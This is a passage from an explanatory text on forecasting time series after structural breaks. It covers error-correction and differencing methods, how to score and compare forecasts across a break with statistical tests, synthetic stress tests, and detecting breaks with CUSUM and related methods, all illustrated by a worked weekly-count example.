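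Hendry's 2004 paper arrives at a closely related remedy by differencing the old model after estimating it. The forecaster writes down the model's formula for next week and its formula for this week, and subtracts one from the other. The two 100s cancel, leaving a forecast of the change:

forecast = latest count + 0.5 × (latest count − previous count)

This forecast equals the old model's forecast plus its latest error, as Castle and colleagues show in their overview. The level of 100 no longer appears in it, so the permanent shift affects the forecast only through a single change of 30 in the differenced data.

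Adding the latest error to the forecast also adds noise, because that error contains last week's shock, which will not recur. The forecaster's new error is next week's shock minus last week's, with a mean squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. The correction adds this noise every week, including those before any break.

| Mean squared error, one week ahead | Before the change | First week | Second week | Third week on |
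|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen autoregression | 100 | 1,000 | 325 | 325 |
| Frozen autoregression, differenced | 200 | 1,100 | 425 | 200 |
| No-change | 133 | 1,033 | 133 | 133 |
| Always 100 | 133 | 1,033 | 1,033 | 1,033 |

In the second week the differenced model forecasts 145, which is 15 too high, because the count has just jumped from about 100 to about 130 and the model adds half of that jump. Clements and Hendry's theory predicts no overshoot because it assumes that the long-run average shifts but the series moves towards it gradually. The count would then average 115 in the first week and 122.5 in the second. The old model would miss by 15 in both weeks, so adding the first week's error to its second forecast would correct that forecast exactly. Here the whole jump arrives in the first week, so the old model's first error is twice as large as those that follow. A forecaster who knows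 this can add only half of the first error, which would give a mean squared error of 125 in the second week, lower than that of the no-change forecast.

The differenced model beats the frozen one in the long run only if the shift exceeds 20, twice the standard deviation of the shocks. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, likewise find that such methods help when the shift is large relative to the shocks. In the weekly example the no-change forecast is better still, and it always beats a differenced autoregression of this simple kind if the coefficient is positive. Differencing is easier to justify when the old model contains useful information that the no-change forecast doesn't use, such as other inputs.

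The 2016 overview tests this on British GDP growth in 2008–2011. An autoregression fitted to data up to 2007 forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, and its forecasts were too high by 1.1 percentage points on average. Its skill against a no-change forecast was −0.04. When Castle and colleagues added the latest error to each forecast, the average error shrank to 0.1 points and skill rose to 0.63. Differencing a vector autoregression similarly reduced its root mean squared error from 2.0 points to 1.1.

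Correcting forecasts of British unemployment for 2009–2014 by adding the latest error raised the best model's root mean squared error from 0.79 to 1.13 points. Unemployment had no level shift in those years, despite the recession. For 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, the corrected or differenced forecasts were the most accurate. The samples are small, with 14 quarters for GDP and six years for each unemployment test, and the overview compares a dozen or more methods in each. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single figure because it matches what the algebra predicts with and without a shift.

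Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise. If the forecaster adds the mean of the last four errors, her mean squared error settles at 100 + 100 ÷ 4 = 125. But she adapts more slowly, and in the second week her forecast is still 7.5 too low. In the GDP test, slower adjustment reduced accuracy. The root mean squared error was 1.35 points when averaging over two quarters and 1.80 when averaging over four, which was worse than the no-change forecast's 1.61.

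All these corrections assume that the latest error will last. If the 130 was an outlier, perhaps because the office counted a batch of late forms in one week, the next count would average 100, but the differenced model would forecast 145. The first error can't distinguish an outlier from a lasting change, so *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* uses the next one. In the weekly example, the frozen model's average errors are 30, −15, 0 after an outlier and 30, 15, 15 after the rule change, while a new upward trend makes them grow.

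Castle, Doornik and Hendry apply this reasoning to British inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in late 2022. They first correct a large forecast error as if it were a one-off. After a second, larger error in the same direction, they test whether a new trend explains both. One resulting set of forecasts tracked inflation through its peak and back down, 16 months ahead. They did this after the event, so it is weaker evidence than forecasts issued at the time.

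### The same series with and without a break

Real episodes like these never show what would have happened without the break, but *SynForecast* includes an experiment that does. Its software generated 300 artificial monthly series of 144 observations each, then the same 300 with one level shift of three times their typical standard deviation. The two versions are identical up to the shift. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The experiment ran five times, with new series each time.

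The table gives the average scaled errors, where lower is better.

| Date of the level shift | Seasonal no-change | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
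| 6 months after | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

Seasonal no-change copies the last 12 months, so a shift before those months doesn't affect it. If the shift comes six months before the origin, six of those 12 months still have the old level. An 18-month forecast uses the old months twice, so 12 of its 18 forecasts are wrong by the whole shift. If the shift comes one month before the origin, 17 of the 18 are wrong. The error increases by 1.14 in the first case and 1.62 in the second, almost exactly the ratio of 12 to 17.

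Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and adjusts it by a fraction of each new error, so it has a built-in correction like those above. If the fraction were 0.3, for example, the estimate would move 30% of the way to the new level after one month and 88% after six. This fits the results, which are poor after one month and good after six. But even a shift six years old raises the method's error by about 9%, probably because fitting to data that include the shift gives a larger fraction than the undisturbed series needs, which makes the forecasts noisier.

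The neural network takes only the last 18 months of data as input. It was the most accurate method when there was no shift, and shifts three or six years old barely affected it. When the shift came six months before the forecast origin, the input mixed 12 months at the old level with six at the new, and the network's error was more than twice that of exponential smoothing. The effect of a shift 18 months before the origin, at the edge of the input window, is uncertain because the 0.33 increase in error has a standard error of 0.23.

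The ranking of the three methods changes with the date of the break, which is a reason to be careful with rankings based on pooled data. When the shift comes after the forecast origin, none of the methods can adjust to it, and their errors are nearly equal. The experiment covers one type of artificial series, one size of shift and one small neural network, so its exact figures will not carry over to other data, but the way each method's errors depend on the months it uses probably will.

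## How to score forecasts across a break

Because the series is invented, the forecaster knows that her frozen model misses by 15 on average after the rule change. With a real series, she has to estimate such figures from the forecasts themselves, and how she groups them can change which method seems best.

### Before, across and after the break

A forecaster can sort forecasts into three groups by the dates of their inputs and targets. In the first group, the inputs and the target all come from the old process, before the break. In the second, the forecast straddles the break: its target comes from the new process, but at least one of its inputs comes from the old one. In the third, the inputs and the target all come from the new process. Scoring a frozen model on this third group is an out-of-distribution evaluation, because the model was fit to data from a different process.

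The size of the straddling group depends on the horizon and on how far back a method's inputs go. The autoregression uses only the latest count, so one of its one-week forecasts and four of its four-week forecasts straddle the rule change. A neural network that uses the last 18 weeks has 18 straddling one-week forecasts, and the same-week-last-year baseline has 52. To score all methods on the same weeks, the forecaster has to start the last group where the method whose inputs go back furthest has only new inputs. If that leaves too few weeks, she can drop that method or plot every method's errors by weeks since the break.

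Some straddling forecasts are made before the break, so their accuracy shows only how well a method used the announcement. Others are made after the break using data from both sides of it, and their accuracy shows how well a method handles a jump in its input data.

Within each group she compares the frozen model, a refitted model and the baselines at the same forecast origins. If one method has no forecasts for the hardest weeks, its average will look too good. Requiring the same origins can exclude many models. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States but kept only six of the 69 models in a public collection, because many of the others had started late, stopped early, skipped weeks or issued forecasts on different weekdays.

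Each forecast may use only data available at its origin. Rossi points out that the GDP figure for a given month can depend on whether a researcher retrieves it at the time or a year later, because agencies revise their figures and sometimes their definitions. If the office's first figures are 10% short, a test that feeds the model the final 130 instead of the original 117 makes the model look better than it was. For the same reason, the forecaster may not pick a window length because it did well after the break, and she may estimate the size of the jump only from the weekly data published by the forecast origin.

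### Why one average misleads

Suppose a forecaster scores one-week forecasts for 104 weeks before the rule change and 26 weeks after it. The refitted model re-estimates its average and coefficient every week from the latest 104 weeks, and its figures are approximate.

| Mean squared error | 104 weeks before | First week | Weeks 2 to 26 | All 130 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen autoregression | 100 | 1,000 | 325 | 150 |
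| Refitted autoregression | 102 | 1,000 | 190 | 126 |
| No-change | 133 | 1,033 | 133 | 140 |

The refitted model has a skill of 0.10 against no-change over the whole period but −0.43 in weeks 2 to 26, so a forecaster who chose it on the overall average would have done better with the baseline during those weeks. The frozen model's skill was 0.25 before the change and −1.4 from the second week on, although its overall skill of −0.07 makes it look about as good as no-change.

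The overall ranking also depends on how many weeks from before the break she includes. The no-change forecast beats the frozen model with 104 of those weeks but loses to it with 143 or more, even though the methods are the same.

Even the average for weeks 2 to 26 doesn't show how the refitted model improves over time. Its mean squared error falls from about 325 in the second week to below 140 in the last, as new weeks replace old ones in its window. A chart of errors by weeks since the change would show her this decline.

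Errors with opposite signs can cancel in an average too. Rossi shows that forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole period did not detect systematic error in either set of forecasts, with p-values of about 0.8. When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows, it detected systematic error in both.

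### Errors that change when the forecasts don't

Many studies scale a model's mean absolute error by dividing it by the no-change forecast's error in the fitting period. A result below 1 is supposed to mean that the model beats the baseline. Suppose the office used to record 50% of events and now records 65%, which makes every count and every random shock 1.3 times as large. Even if the forecaster finds the exact new parameters, her mean absolute error rises from 8.0 to 10.4. The no-change error in the fitting period was 9.2, so her scaled error rises from 0.87 to 1.13, and the model seems to have become worse than the baseline. But the no-change error on the new data has also risen, to 12.0, and the model's skill is still 0.25. She can avoid this problem by dividing by the no-change error from the same weeks as the model's error.

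New data can also be easier or harder for every method, because calmer or more variable shocks change the errors of the model and the baseline together. Skill corrects for this, but it also depends on how persistent the series is. The best possible one-week skill against no-change is (1 − coefficient) ÷ 2 in this kind of series, which is 0.25 for a coefficient of 0.5 and 0.10 for a coefficient of 0.8. A drop in skill from 0.25 to 0.10 may therefore mean only that the series has become more persistent, which makes the no-change baseline harder to beat. A second baseline, such as the new average, helps to reveal this.

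The series used as the truth may also have changed. A forecast of 100 reports under the old rule isn't necessarily wrong if the office then publishes 130 under the new one. The forecaster can score it against the new figure to measure how useful it was to someone planning for the published count, or convert the new figure to the old rule first to measure how well the model predicted the underlying events. The conversion adds its own error, since the overlap period gave a ratio of 1.33 instead of 1.30. Similarly, if she scores against first figures that run 10% short, a biased forecast of 117 will look better than a correct forecast of 130. She should decide which version counts as the truth before she looks at any scores.

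### What ten weeks can show

Ten weeks after the change, she wants to know whether the frozen model is really worse than no-change. The usual method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995. For each week she calculates the difference d between the two squared errors, and then

test statistic = √(number of weeks) × average of d ÷ standard deviation of d

The standard deviation has to allow for correlation between nearby weeks. If the two methods are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

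In the example, d averages about 192, with a standard deviation of about 325. Over ten weeks the statistic will be around √10 × 192 ÷ 325, or 1.87. She has less than an even chance of a significant result, even though the frozen model's mean squared error is more than twice the baseline's. She would need about 23 weeks for an 80% chance. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. She would need about 58 weeks for the same chance of showing that a model with the exact new parameters beats no-change. An insignificant result after ten weeks is therefore almost no evidence that two methods are equally good.

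The test can also fail because of a single extreme week. Suppose one method knew the size of the jump from an overlap period and beat the other by 900 squared units in the first week, and the two were equally accurate for the next nine. The average of d is 90 and its standard deviation is 285, so the statistic is √10 × 90 ÷ 285 = 1. If the first week's difference had been 9,000, the average and the standard deviation would both be ten times larger and the statistic would still be 1. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that, in general, the statistic approaches 1 in absolute value as the shock grows, even when one method is consistently better in all the other weeks.

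Iacone and colleagues compare survey forecasts of US nominal GDP with a naive forecast. The test finds the survey more accurate only when the few quarters of the COVID-19 recession and recovery are excluded. They recommend leaving such periods out of the main comparison and examining them separately.

When the date is known, as with an announced break, they use a test by the econometrician Donald Andrews. It measures how far that period's d lies from the average and compares this distance with those in ordinary periods. If it exceeds 95% of them, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test works for a single week and doesn't require a normal distribution, but it needs enough ordinary weeks to estimate what is unusual, all from one stable process.

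Lasting changes cause a related problem. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the average of d moves over time, the standard calculation treats the movement as noise, so the test becomes too cautious and can miss real differences. Their version measures the noise around a local average. This makes a comparison over the whole period more reliable, but a forecaster choosing a method for next week still needs to know how the methods performed after the break.

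### Comparing methods over time

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed two tests for when the relative accuracy of two forecasts changes over time. In the fluctuation test, the forecaster calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic in a window that rolls forward one step at a time, then takes the largest value. With so many windows, one will often pass 1.96 by chance, so the test uses a higher threshold. The one-time reversal test is for a sudden switch in relative accuracy. The forecaster splits the test period at every possible date, tests at each split whether d averages zero on both sides, and again compares the largest result with a raised threshold.

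Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole period since 1973, a random walk has a slightly lower mean squared error than a model based on the two countries' interest rates (0.0245 against 0.0249), but the difference is not significant in the standard tests. In rolling windows, the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but lost its advantage afterwards.

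Iacone and colleagues report that, in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the fluctuation test is unreliable when a window covers only a tenth of the test period. A ten-week window in a 130-week test period would be even shorter. But long windows make brief changes hard to detect. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest checking d with ordinary tests for a change in the average.

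When a break is announced, the forecaster can split the data at the announced date. She then doesn't need to search for the date of the first reversal or use the higher threshold that a search requires. But there may be a later reversal whose date she doesn't know. In the example, the refitted model overtakes the no-change forecast about half a year after the rule change, and a search can help find that date.

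All these tests assume that she looks once, at the end. In practice she will look every week and be tempted to stop when a result becomes significant, which raises the risk of a false alarm. A model confidence set is the group of methods that could still be the best, given the evidence. At a level of 90%, it has at least a 90% chance of containing the best ones. Arnold and colleagues developed a sequential version that extends this guarantee to all weeks together, so she can look as often as she likes. In their simulations of weekly looks, an ordinary model confidence set kept the best method in only about 80% of runs instead of 90%.

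One version of the method works like a series of bets. To test whether method A is at least as good as method B, the forecaster starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each week that A will have the larger error. After each week she multiplies the stake by 1 + λ × (A's error − B's error), with λ fixed in advance and small enough that she can't lose everything. If A is at least as good every week, the bets are never in her favour, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. If it does reach 10, she has strong evidence against A. With more than two methods, she averages the stakes and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The differences in error must be bounded or otherwise well behaved, and differences in squared error may not be.

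This version is meant to find the methods that are best every week, so there is no reason to readmit a method that drops out. After a break, it is more useful to define the best method as the one with the lowest average error so far. This weaker definition allows a method to leave the set and come back.

Arnold and colleagues tested the weaker version on wind gusts in Germany. The German weather service's computer model produces an ensemble, a set of possible future states of the atmosphere, and statistical methods correct its systematic errors. They compared the raw ensemble with eight such methods at 166 weather stations. They fitted the methods to data from December 2010 to the end of 2015, froze them and scored their 18-hour forecasts from 2016 to June 2023. Three updates to the weather model, in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021, greatly changed its systematic errors, and hence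 the inputs to the frozen methods.

Averaged over all stations, two methods based on neural networks stayed in the set throughout. The others dropped out one by one, starting with the raw ensemble, and none returned. Results varied more at single stations. At 56 stations, methods that dropped out stayed out. At 55, some returned towards the end, and the sets grew after the 2021 update. At the other 55, at least one method left and re-entered repeatedly. A third neural network was in the set at more stations after the 2021 update than before it.

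The two leading corrections stayed ahead of the raw ensemble through three announced breaks without being refitted. The study includes no refitted versions for comparison, so it can't show whether freezing them was the right choice. Its averages also start in 2016, so the score of a method that improved in 2021 still includes five years of earlier losses. A forecaster who wants to know which method is best now can start a new average on the date of the break.

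A method that lets you check the results every week needs more data. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) measured how much more for interval forecasts. With enough data for the Diebold–Mariano test to detect a difference in 74–84% of cases, a sequential method detected it in only 12–38%. It needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many observations to match the test. If that ratio held for the weekly count, rejecting the frozen model would take 44 to 76 weeks instead of 23.

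### Time to recovery

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring how fast a model adapts by its time to recovery, as part of an argument against universal pretrained forecasting models. Time to recovery is the number of steps after a break until the model's error is first no larger than its average error in a stable period before the break. It is natural to report because people who rely on a forecast want to know how long it will be unreliable.

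Taken literally, though, the definition depends on the error of a single forecast, so a model that never adapts can meet it by luck. The frozen autoregression's mean absolute error was 8.0 before the rule change. Afterwards its error is 15 plus a random shock, and the total falls between −8 and 8 in 23% of weeks. By this definition the frozen model "recovers" after about four weeks on average, although its forecasts stay 15 too low indefinitely. Averaging the error over, say, eight weeks makes these false recoveries much rarer.

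Averaging doesn't help when the new process is noisier. If the rule records 30% more of everything, even a model with the exact new parameters has a mean absolute error of 10.4. Its average error never settles back to 8.0, so its recovery time is infinite, although no model could forecast better. A model can also seem to recover when it hasn't. If the average shifts by only 10 and the standard deviation of the shocks falls to 5, the frozen model is 5 too low on average, which doubles its mean squared error compared with a correct model. But its mean absolute error is 5.8, below the old 8.0, so it seems to recover immediately.

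Each method is also compared with its own past accuracy. No-change recovers in the second week after the rule change, when its mean squared error is back to its normal 133. The autoregression refitted on 104 weeks takes about two years to return fully to its normal 102, although it is more accurate than no-change for most of that time. A better measure would be the number of weeks until the model's skill, averaged over several weeks, returns to its earlier level. This works in the noisier example, where a correct model's skill is still 0.25, but it fails if the carry-over coefficient changes. In that case she can count the weeks until the model first beats the best baseline on the new data.

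### Synthetic stress tests and real breaks

Real breaks are rare and each happens once, so researchers also create artificial ones. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting methods on six energy and weather datasets. Each method forecast the next 96 observations from the previous 336, once with the original history and once with a faulty version. The two milder faults were a short shock displaced in time and a disturbance in how several series move together. The two severe ones were a change of trend, level and seasonal pattern combined with missing data, and a sensor failure that spreads to other series. Each type of fault had five levels of difficulty.

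The methods ranked nearly the same under the milder faults as on clean data, with rank correlations above 0.92, but under the severe faults the correlations were close to zero. Across all faults, the correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.54, so the more accurate methods tended to lose more accuracy. The pretrained model TimesFM had the second-lowest mean squared error on clean data, at 0.52, but averaged 163 on faulty data. The error of LSTM, a simple recurrent neural network, rose only from 0.73 to 0.78.

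These results measure robustness to faulty input, not adaptation to a structural break. Zhao and colleagues changed only the history and left the target as it was. In the weekly-count example, the history would jump to 130 while the outcomes stayed near 100, so a method should ignore the jump, as it should a broken sensor. After a real rule change the outcomes stay near 130, and a method that ignores the jump will fail. The no-change forecast follows the latest value, so its error in the test rose from 1.2 to 130. A method that ignored its input altogether would score as perfectly robust, since its error would be the same with and without the fault. The ranking is therefore useful when sensors may be faulty, but it may be close to the reverse of what a forecaster needs after a lasting shift.

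A synthetic test can include lasting shifts. In the *SynForecast* experiment, the new level continued into the months being forecast, so methods that adjusted to it did well. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, set out a general design that allows for changes to the target as well as the history. Each test case describes an event and includes a few meaningful quantities that the tester can vary, such as the event's size and duration. They mainly argue that tests should show under what conditions a model fails and why, not only its average error. They say that adding random noise to clean data can't show this, because real failures have a structure that independent noise lacks. A tester can also make a constructed event more severe and see how the errors grow, which is impossible with a historical episode. Pretrained models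 are also less likely to have seen an artificial break than a real one, which may be in their training data.

Synthetic tests also ease the shortage of data. With 300 artificial series instead of ten weeks of one series, even small differences between methods can be measured. But the tests can't show whether the artificial break resembles the one that will happen. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit of *TS-Fault*, whose faults they modelled on documented failures but did not take from incident records. A real break combines changes that a tester may not think of, such as a new level, later publication and a shift in who reports, all in the same week. From a single real break, however, a tester can't tell which of these changes caused the errors, or how the methods would have ranked if the jump had been half as large.

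When a break is announced in advance, the forecaster can simulate it on her real data before the rules change. She multiplies her weekly counts by a plausible jump, such as 1.3, from some past date onward, in both the histories and the targets, and scores all her methods around that date. Repeating this for many dates and several plausible jump sizes helps her choose a method for the first weeks after the break, when there are too few real data to compare methods. If the real errors then differ clearly from the simulated ones, the new rule has probably changed something besides the size of the counts.

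## Finding a loss of accuracy in the forecast errors

Showing that a model is worse than a baseline takes many weeks, because both sets of errors are noisy. A forecaster can often learn sooner that something is wrong by comparing the model's new errors with its old ones. If the office announced the break, she only needs to compare the errors before and after it once. Otherwise, she has to check every week, and some weeks will look bad by chance.

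### When the date is known

Before the rule change, the frozen autoregression's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10. From the second week after it, they average 15. If the model were still right, the average of n new errors would have a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √n, so she calculates

test statistic = √n × average error ÷ 10

which will be around 1.5 × √n. After four weeks she has at least an 80% chance of a value above 1.96, whereas the Diebold–Mariano comparison with no-change needed 23 weeks. The gain in speed comes from asking an easier question. Four weeks can show that the forecasts are too low, but not that another method would do better. If the average had jumped by only 10, the errors would average 5, and after about 32 weeks she would probably have a significant result against a model that still beats no-change.

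In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test of the parameters themselves. The forecaster fits the model to the old weeks, to the new weeks and to all the weeks together, and adds up the squared errors of each fit. Two separate fits always leave a smaller total than one shared fit, because they have twice as many parameters to adjust. The test measures whether the reduction is larger than chance would produce:

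F = [(S all − S before − S after) ÷ k] ÷ [(S before + S after) ÷ (n − 2k)]

Here S is a sum of squared errors, k is the number of parameters in the model and n is the total number of weeks. Suppose she uses 104 weeks from before the new rule and weeks 2 to 11 under it. The squared errors typically total about 11,000 for the two separate fits combined and about 12,530 for the shared fit. With two parameters, F is (1,530 ÷ 2) ÷ (11,000 ÷ 110), or about 7.7. If the parameters had not changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5% of the time, so she concludes that they changed. The calculation assumes that the shocks are equally variable in both periods.

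A change in the parameters is not the same as a loss of accuracy, as Rossi's examples showed. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, therefore test the losses directly. They define a surprise loss for each forecast:

surprise loss = loss on the new observation − average loss in the fitting period

If the model forecasts as well as its past performance suggested, the surprise losses average about zero. The test statistic is √n times their average, divided by an estimate of their standard deviation that allows for correlation between weeks and for the limited length of the fitting period. A value above 1.645 indicates a forecast breakdown at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because forecasters usually worry only about losses that are larger than expected.

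With squared errors, the frozen model's average surprise loss is about 325 − 100 = 225. Over ten weeks, the adjusted standard deviation is about 347, so the statistic is around √10 × 225 ÷ 347, or 2.0. The test of the average error would give 4.7 over the same weeks. Squaring the errors makes the test slower to detect a bias but allows it to detect other kinds of failure too. Giacomini and Rossi show that the forecaster can use the plain error as the loss instead, which makes the test almost the same as the test of the average error.

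A small part of the surprise loss arises even without a break. A fitted model partly fits the noise in its fitting period, so its errors are smaller there than on new data. For a linear model with k parameters, the difference is about 2 × k × shock variance ÷ fitting weeks. That is 4 for the autoregression fitted to 104 weeks, but 38 for a model with 20 parameters. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this difference. In their simulations this corrected the test in nearly all cases, but the test still gave too many false alarms for a frozen model fitted to only 50 observations.

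They also simulated inflation data from a rule that never changed, using the real US unemployment rate as its input. A standard test for structural breaks found a break every time because the behaviour of unemployment had changed. The forecast breakdown test correctly found the model reliable. On real data, they found some evidence that forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment had broken down, and linked this to more volatile inflation and to changes in the central bank's behaviour.

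The forecaster should run this test on a model with a fixed fitting window, not on the one she keeps refitting. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) compares fixed, rolling and expanding windows and finds that the test has the most power with a fixed one. Refitting adapts the model to the new data, which improves its forecasts but makes the loss of accuracy harder to detect. In weeks 2 to 26, refitting the autoregression on 104 weeks reduces its average surprise loss from 225 to at most 90. The figure is lower in practice because the new weeks also raise the average loss in the fitting window.

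Refitting weakens the test more when the model's inputs include past values of the series it forecasts, as the autoregression's do. A shift inside the fitting window pushes the estimated coefficient towards 1, and the model then makes one large error at the break and ordinary errors afterwards. Perron and Yamamoto found that the larger the shift, the more its effect on the losses resembles a single outlier, so the test can become less likely to detect larger shifts. A forecaster who refits for her published forecasts can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the old model for testing.

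One criticism of Giacomini and Rossi's test is that it requires a known break date, which researchers usually don't have. This isn't a problem for an announced break if the forecaster takes the date from the announcement. If she picks the date because the errors started to look bad there, the test's usual significance thresholds no longer apply.

### Searching for an unknown date

To test afterwards for a break at an unknown date, researchers calculate the statistic for every possible date and compare the largest value with a higher threshold. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* reports simulations in which one popular test of this kind can lose all its power as the shift in the average grows. Perron and Yamamoto explain that this often happens because the data used to estimate the noise contain the shift, so the shift itself counts as noise. They recommend two tests that allow for more than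 one change, both with a fixed fitting window.

Someone who publishes a forecast every week needs to know about a break soon after it happens. But repeating the test of the average error each week, and acting when the test statistic first exceeds 1.96, gives too many false alarms. Even with a perfect model, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% within ten weeks and about 32% within 50 weeks, and it approaches 100% as the testing continues.

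The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. Each week the forecaster adds the new error to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the sum falls below zero, she resets it to zero. She raises an alarm when it passes a threshold:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − allowance)

The usual allowance is half the average error she wants to detect, here 7.5. The sum then tends to fall by 7.5 a week when the errors average zero and to rise by 7.5 a week when they average 15. The table applies the rule to invented counts, with a threshold of 30.

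| Week | Reports | Frozen model's forecast | Error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-last under the old rule | 112 | 100 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Second-last | 102 | 106 | −4 | 0 |
| Last | 110 | 101 | 9 | 1.5 |
| First under the new rule | 126 | 105 | 21 | 15 |
| Second | 130 | 113 | 17 | 24.5 |
| Third | 129 | 115 | 14 | 31 (alarm) |

A perfect model misses by more than 20 about once in 20 weeks, so no single error here is cause for alarm. The alarm comes from three large errors in a row with the same sign. An outlier affects the sum differently. If one batch of late forms adds 30 to a single week, the sum rises by about 22.5. The frozen model then forecasts too high the next week, with an average error of −15, and the sum falls back to about zero.

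The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The next table gives approximate averages for the example, assuming normally distributed shocks and counting the first week under the new rule as week 1.

| Threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect the rule change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 450 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 2,050 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 9,200 | 5.7 |

Raising the threshold by 10 reports adds a little over a week of delay and makes false alarms about four and a half times rarer. At a threshold of 30, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 11%. To watch for falls as well as rises, she needs a second sum, which doubles the rate of false alarms.

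These figures depend on the size of the shift and on the model's accuracy before it. If the rule change raised the average by only 10, the errors would average 5, which is less than the allowance, and the same test would take about 40 weeks to detect the shift. An allowance of 2.5 with a threshold of 71 gives as few false alarms and would take about 25 weeks. The old model may also be slightly wrong, since an average estimated from 104 weeks is typically off by about 2 reports. If her estimate is 2 too low, her errors average 1 instead of 0 before any break, and false alarms come every 260 weeks instead of every 450.

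How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what she does about them. If she spends an hour checking each one, she can set a low threshold. If she changes the model, a false alarm can make the forecasts worse, as adding the latest error back did before the rule change. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes the same risk for corrections to frozen models in general. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023), which searches for breaks in the forecast losses, warns that fitting only to data after an estimated break can give worse forecasts than ignoring the break.

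In *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, a Bank of England working paper, Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual tests give so much weight to avoiding false alarms that, in small samples, they often miss breakdowns in accuracy. They propose a procedure that takes into account how much a missed break would harm policy.

### Starting the count on the announced date

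The CUSUM pays for not knowing the date with a steady supply of false alarms, which a forecaster with an announced date can largely avoid. Suppose she starts a sum on the announced date, adds each error minus 7.5 as before, but never resets it to zero. The quantity

exp(0.15 × sum)

is then the stake in a bet against the old model, like the stakes that Arnold and colleagues use to compare methods. The weekly factor averages exactly 1 if the model is still right, so by Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The stake reaches 20 when the sum reaches 20 reports. In the worked table, the sum since the announced date is 13.5 after the first week and 23 after the second, so she has an alarm in week 2, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the series.

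The same bet works badly when the date of the break is unknown. After a quiet year, the sum would average about −390, and once a break occurred it would take about another year to climb back. Resetting the sum to zero avoids this, but each reset in effect starts a new bet, with another chance of a false alarm.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use bets of this kind to check whether forecast probabilities match what happens. They made monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models, such as no-change and autoregressions, generally gave reliable probabilities. Larger models with many economic inputs tended to be overconfident, and failed markedly in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests over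 the full period often missed such episodes. For horizons longer than one month, successive forecast errors overlap, so simply multiplying the bets together is no longer valid. Grob and colleagues instead run a separate bet for each set of non-overlapping forecasts, average the bets, and apply a stricter threshold.

Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, tracks the probability of every possible date for the latest break. Each week, the forecaster calculates how likely the new error was for each possible date, given the errors since then. She multiplies the old probabilities by these likelihoods, sets aside a small share for a break this week and rescales everything to add up to 1.

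The three errors after the rule change in the worked table are 21, 17 and 14. If she assumes a 1% chance of a break in any week, and that a break would give the errors a new average, probably within 40 of zero, the probability that a break has occurred in these weeks is 3% after the first error, 9% after the second and 18% after the third. If the office had announced a change and she thought beforehand that it had an even chance of shifting the errors, the probabilities would be 72%, 89% and 95%. The two sets of results differ only because she started with a different probability of a break. The method makes that starting probability explicit, so anyone who disagrees with 50% can redo the calculation with another figure.

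### Errors or raw data

Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, argue for monitoring the forecast errors instead of the data themselves, in this case the weekly counts. Real series have seasons, trends and carry-over from one period to the next, and a detector applied to the counts has to allow for all of them. A detector that fits a new model after each possible break needs at least as many new observations as the model has parameters, which can mean a full season of data. A good forecasting model has already removed these patterns, so its errors are close to independent noise, and a simple CUSUM can find a change in them. The method uses only the errors, so it works with any source of forecasts, including human judgement.

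They show that a shift in the average also appears in an autoregression's errors, by the same formula that gave 15 for the weekly count. They also monitor the squared errors, whose average rises by the change in the shocks' variance plus the square of the new bias.

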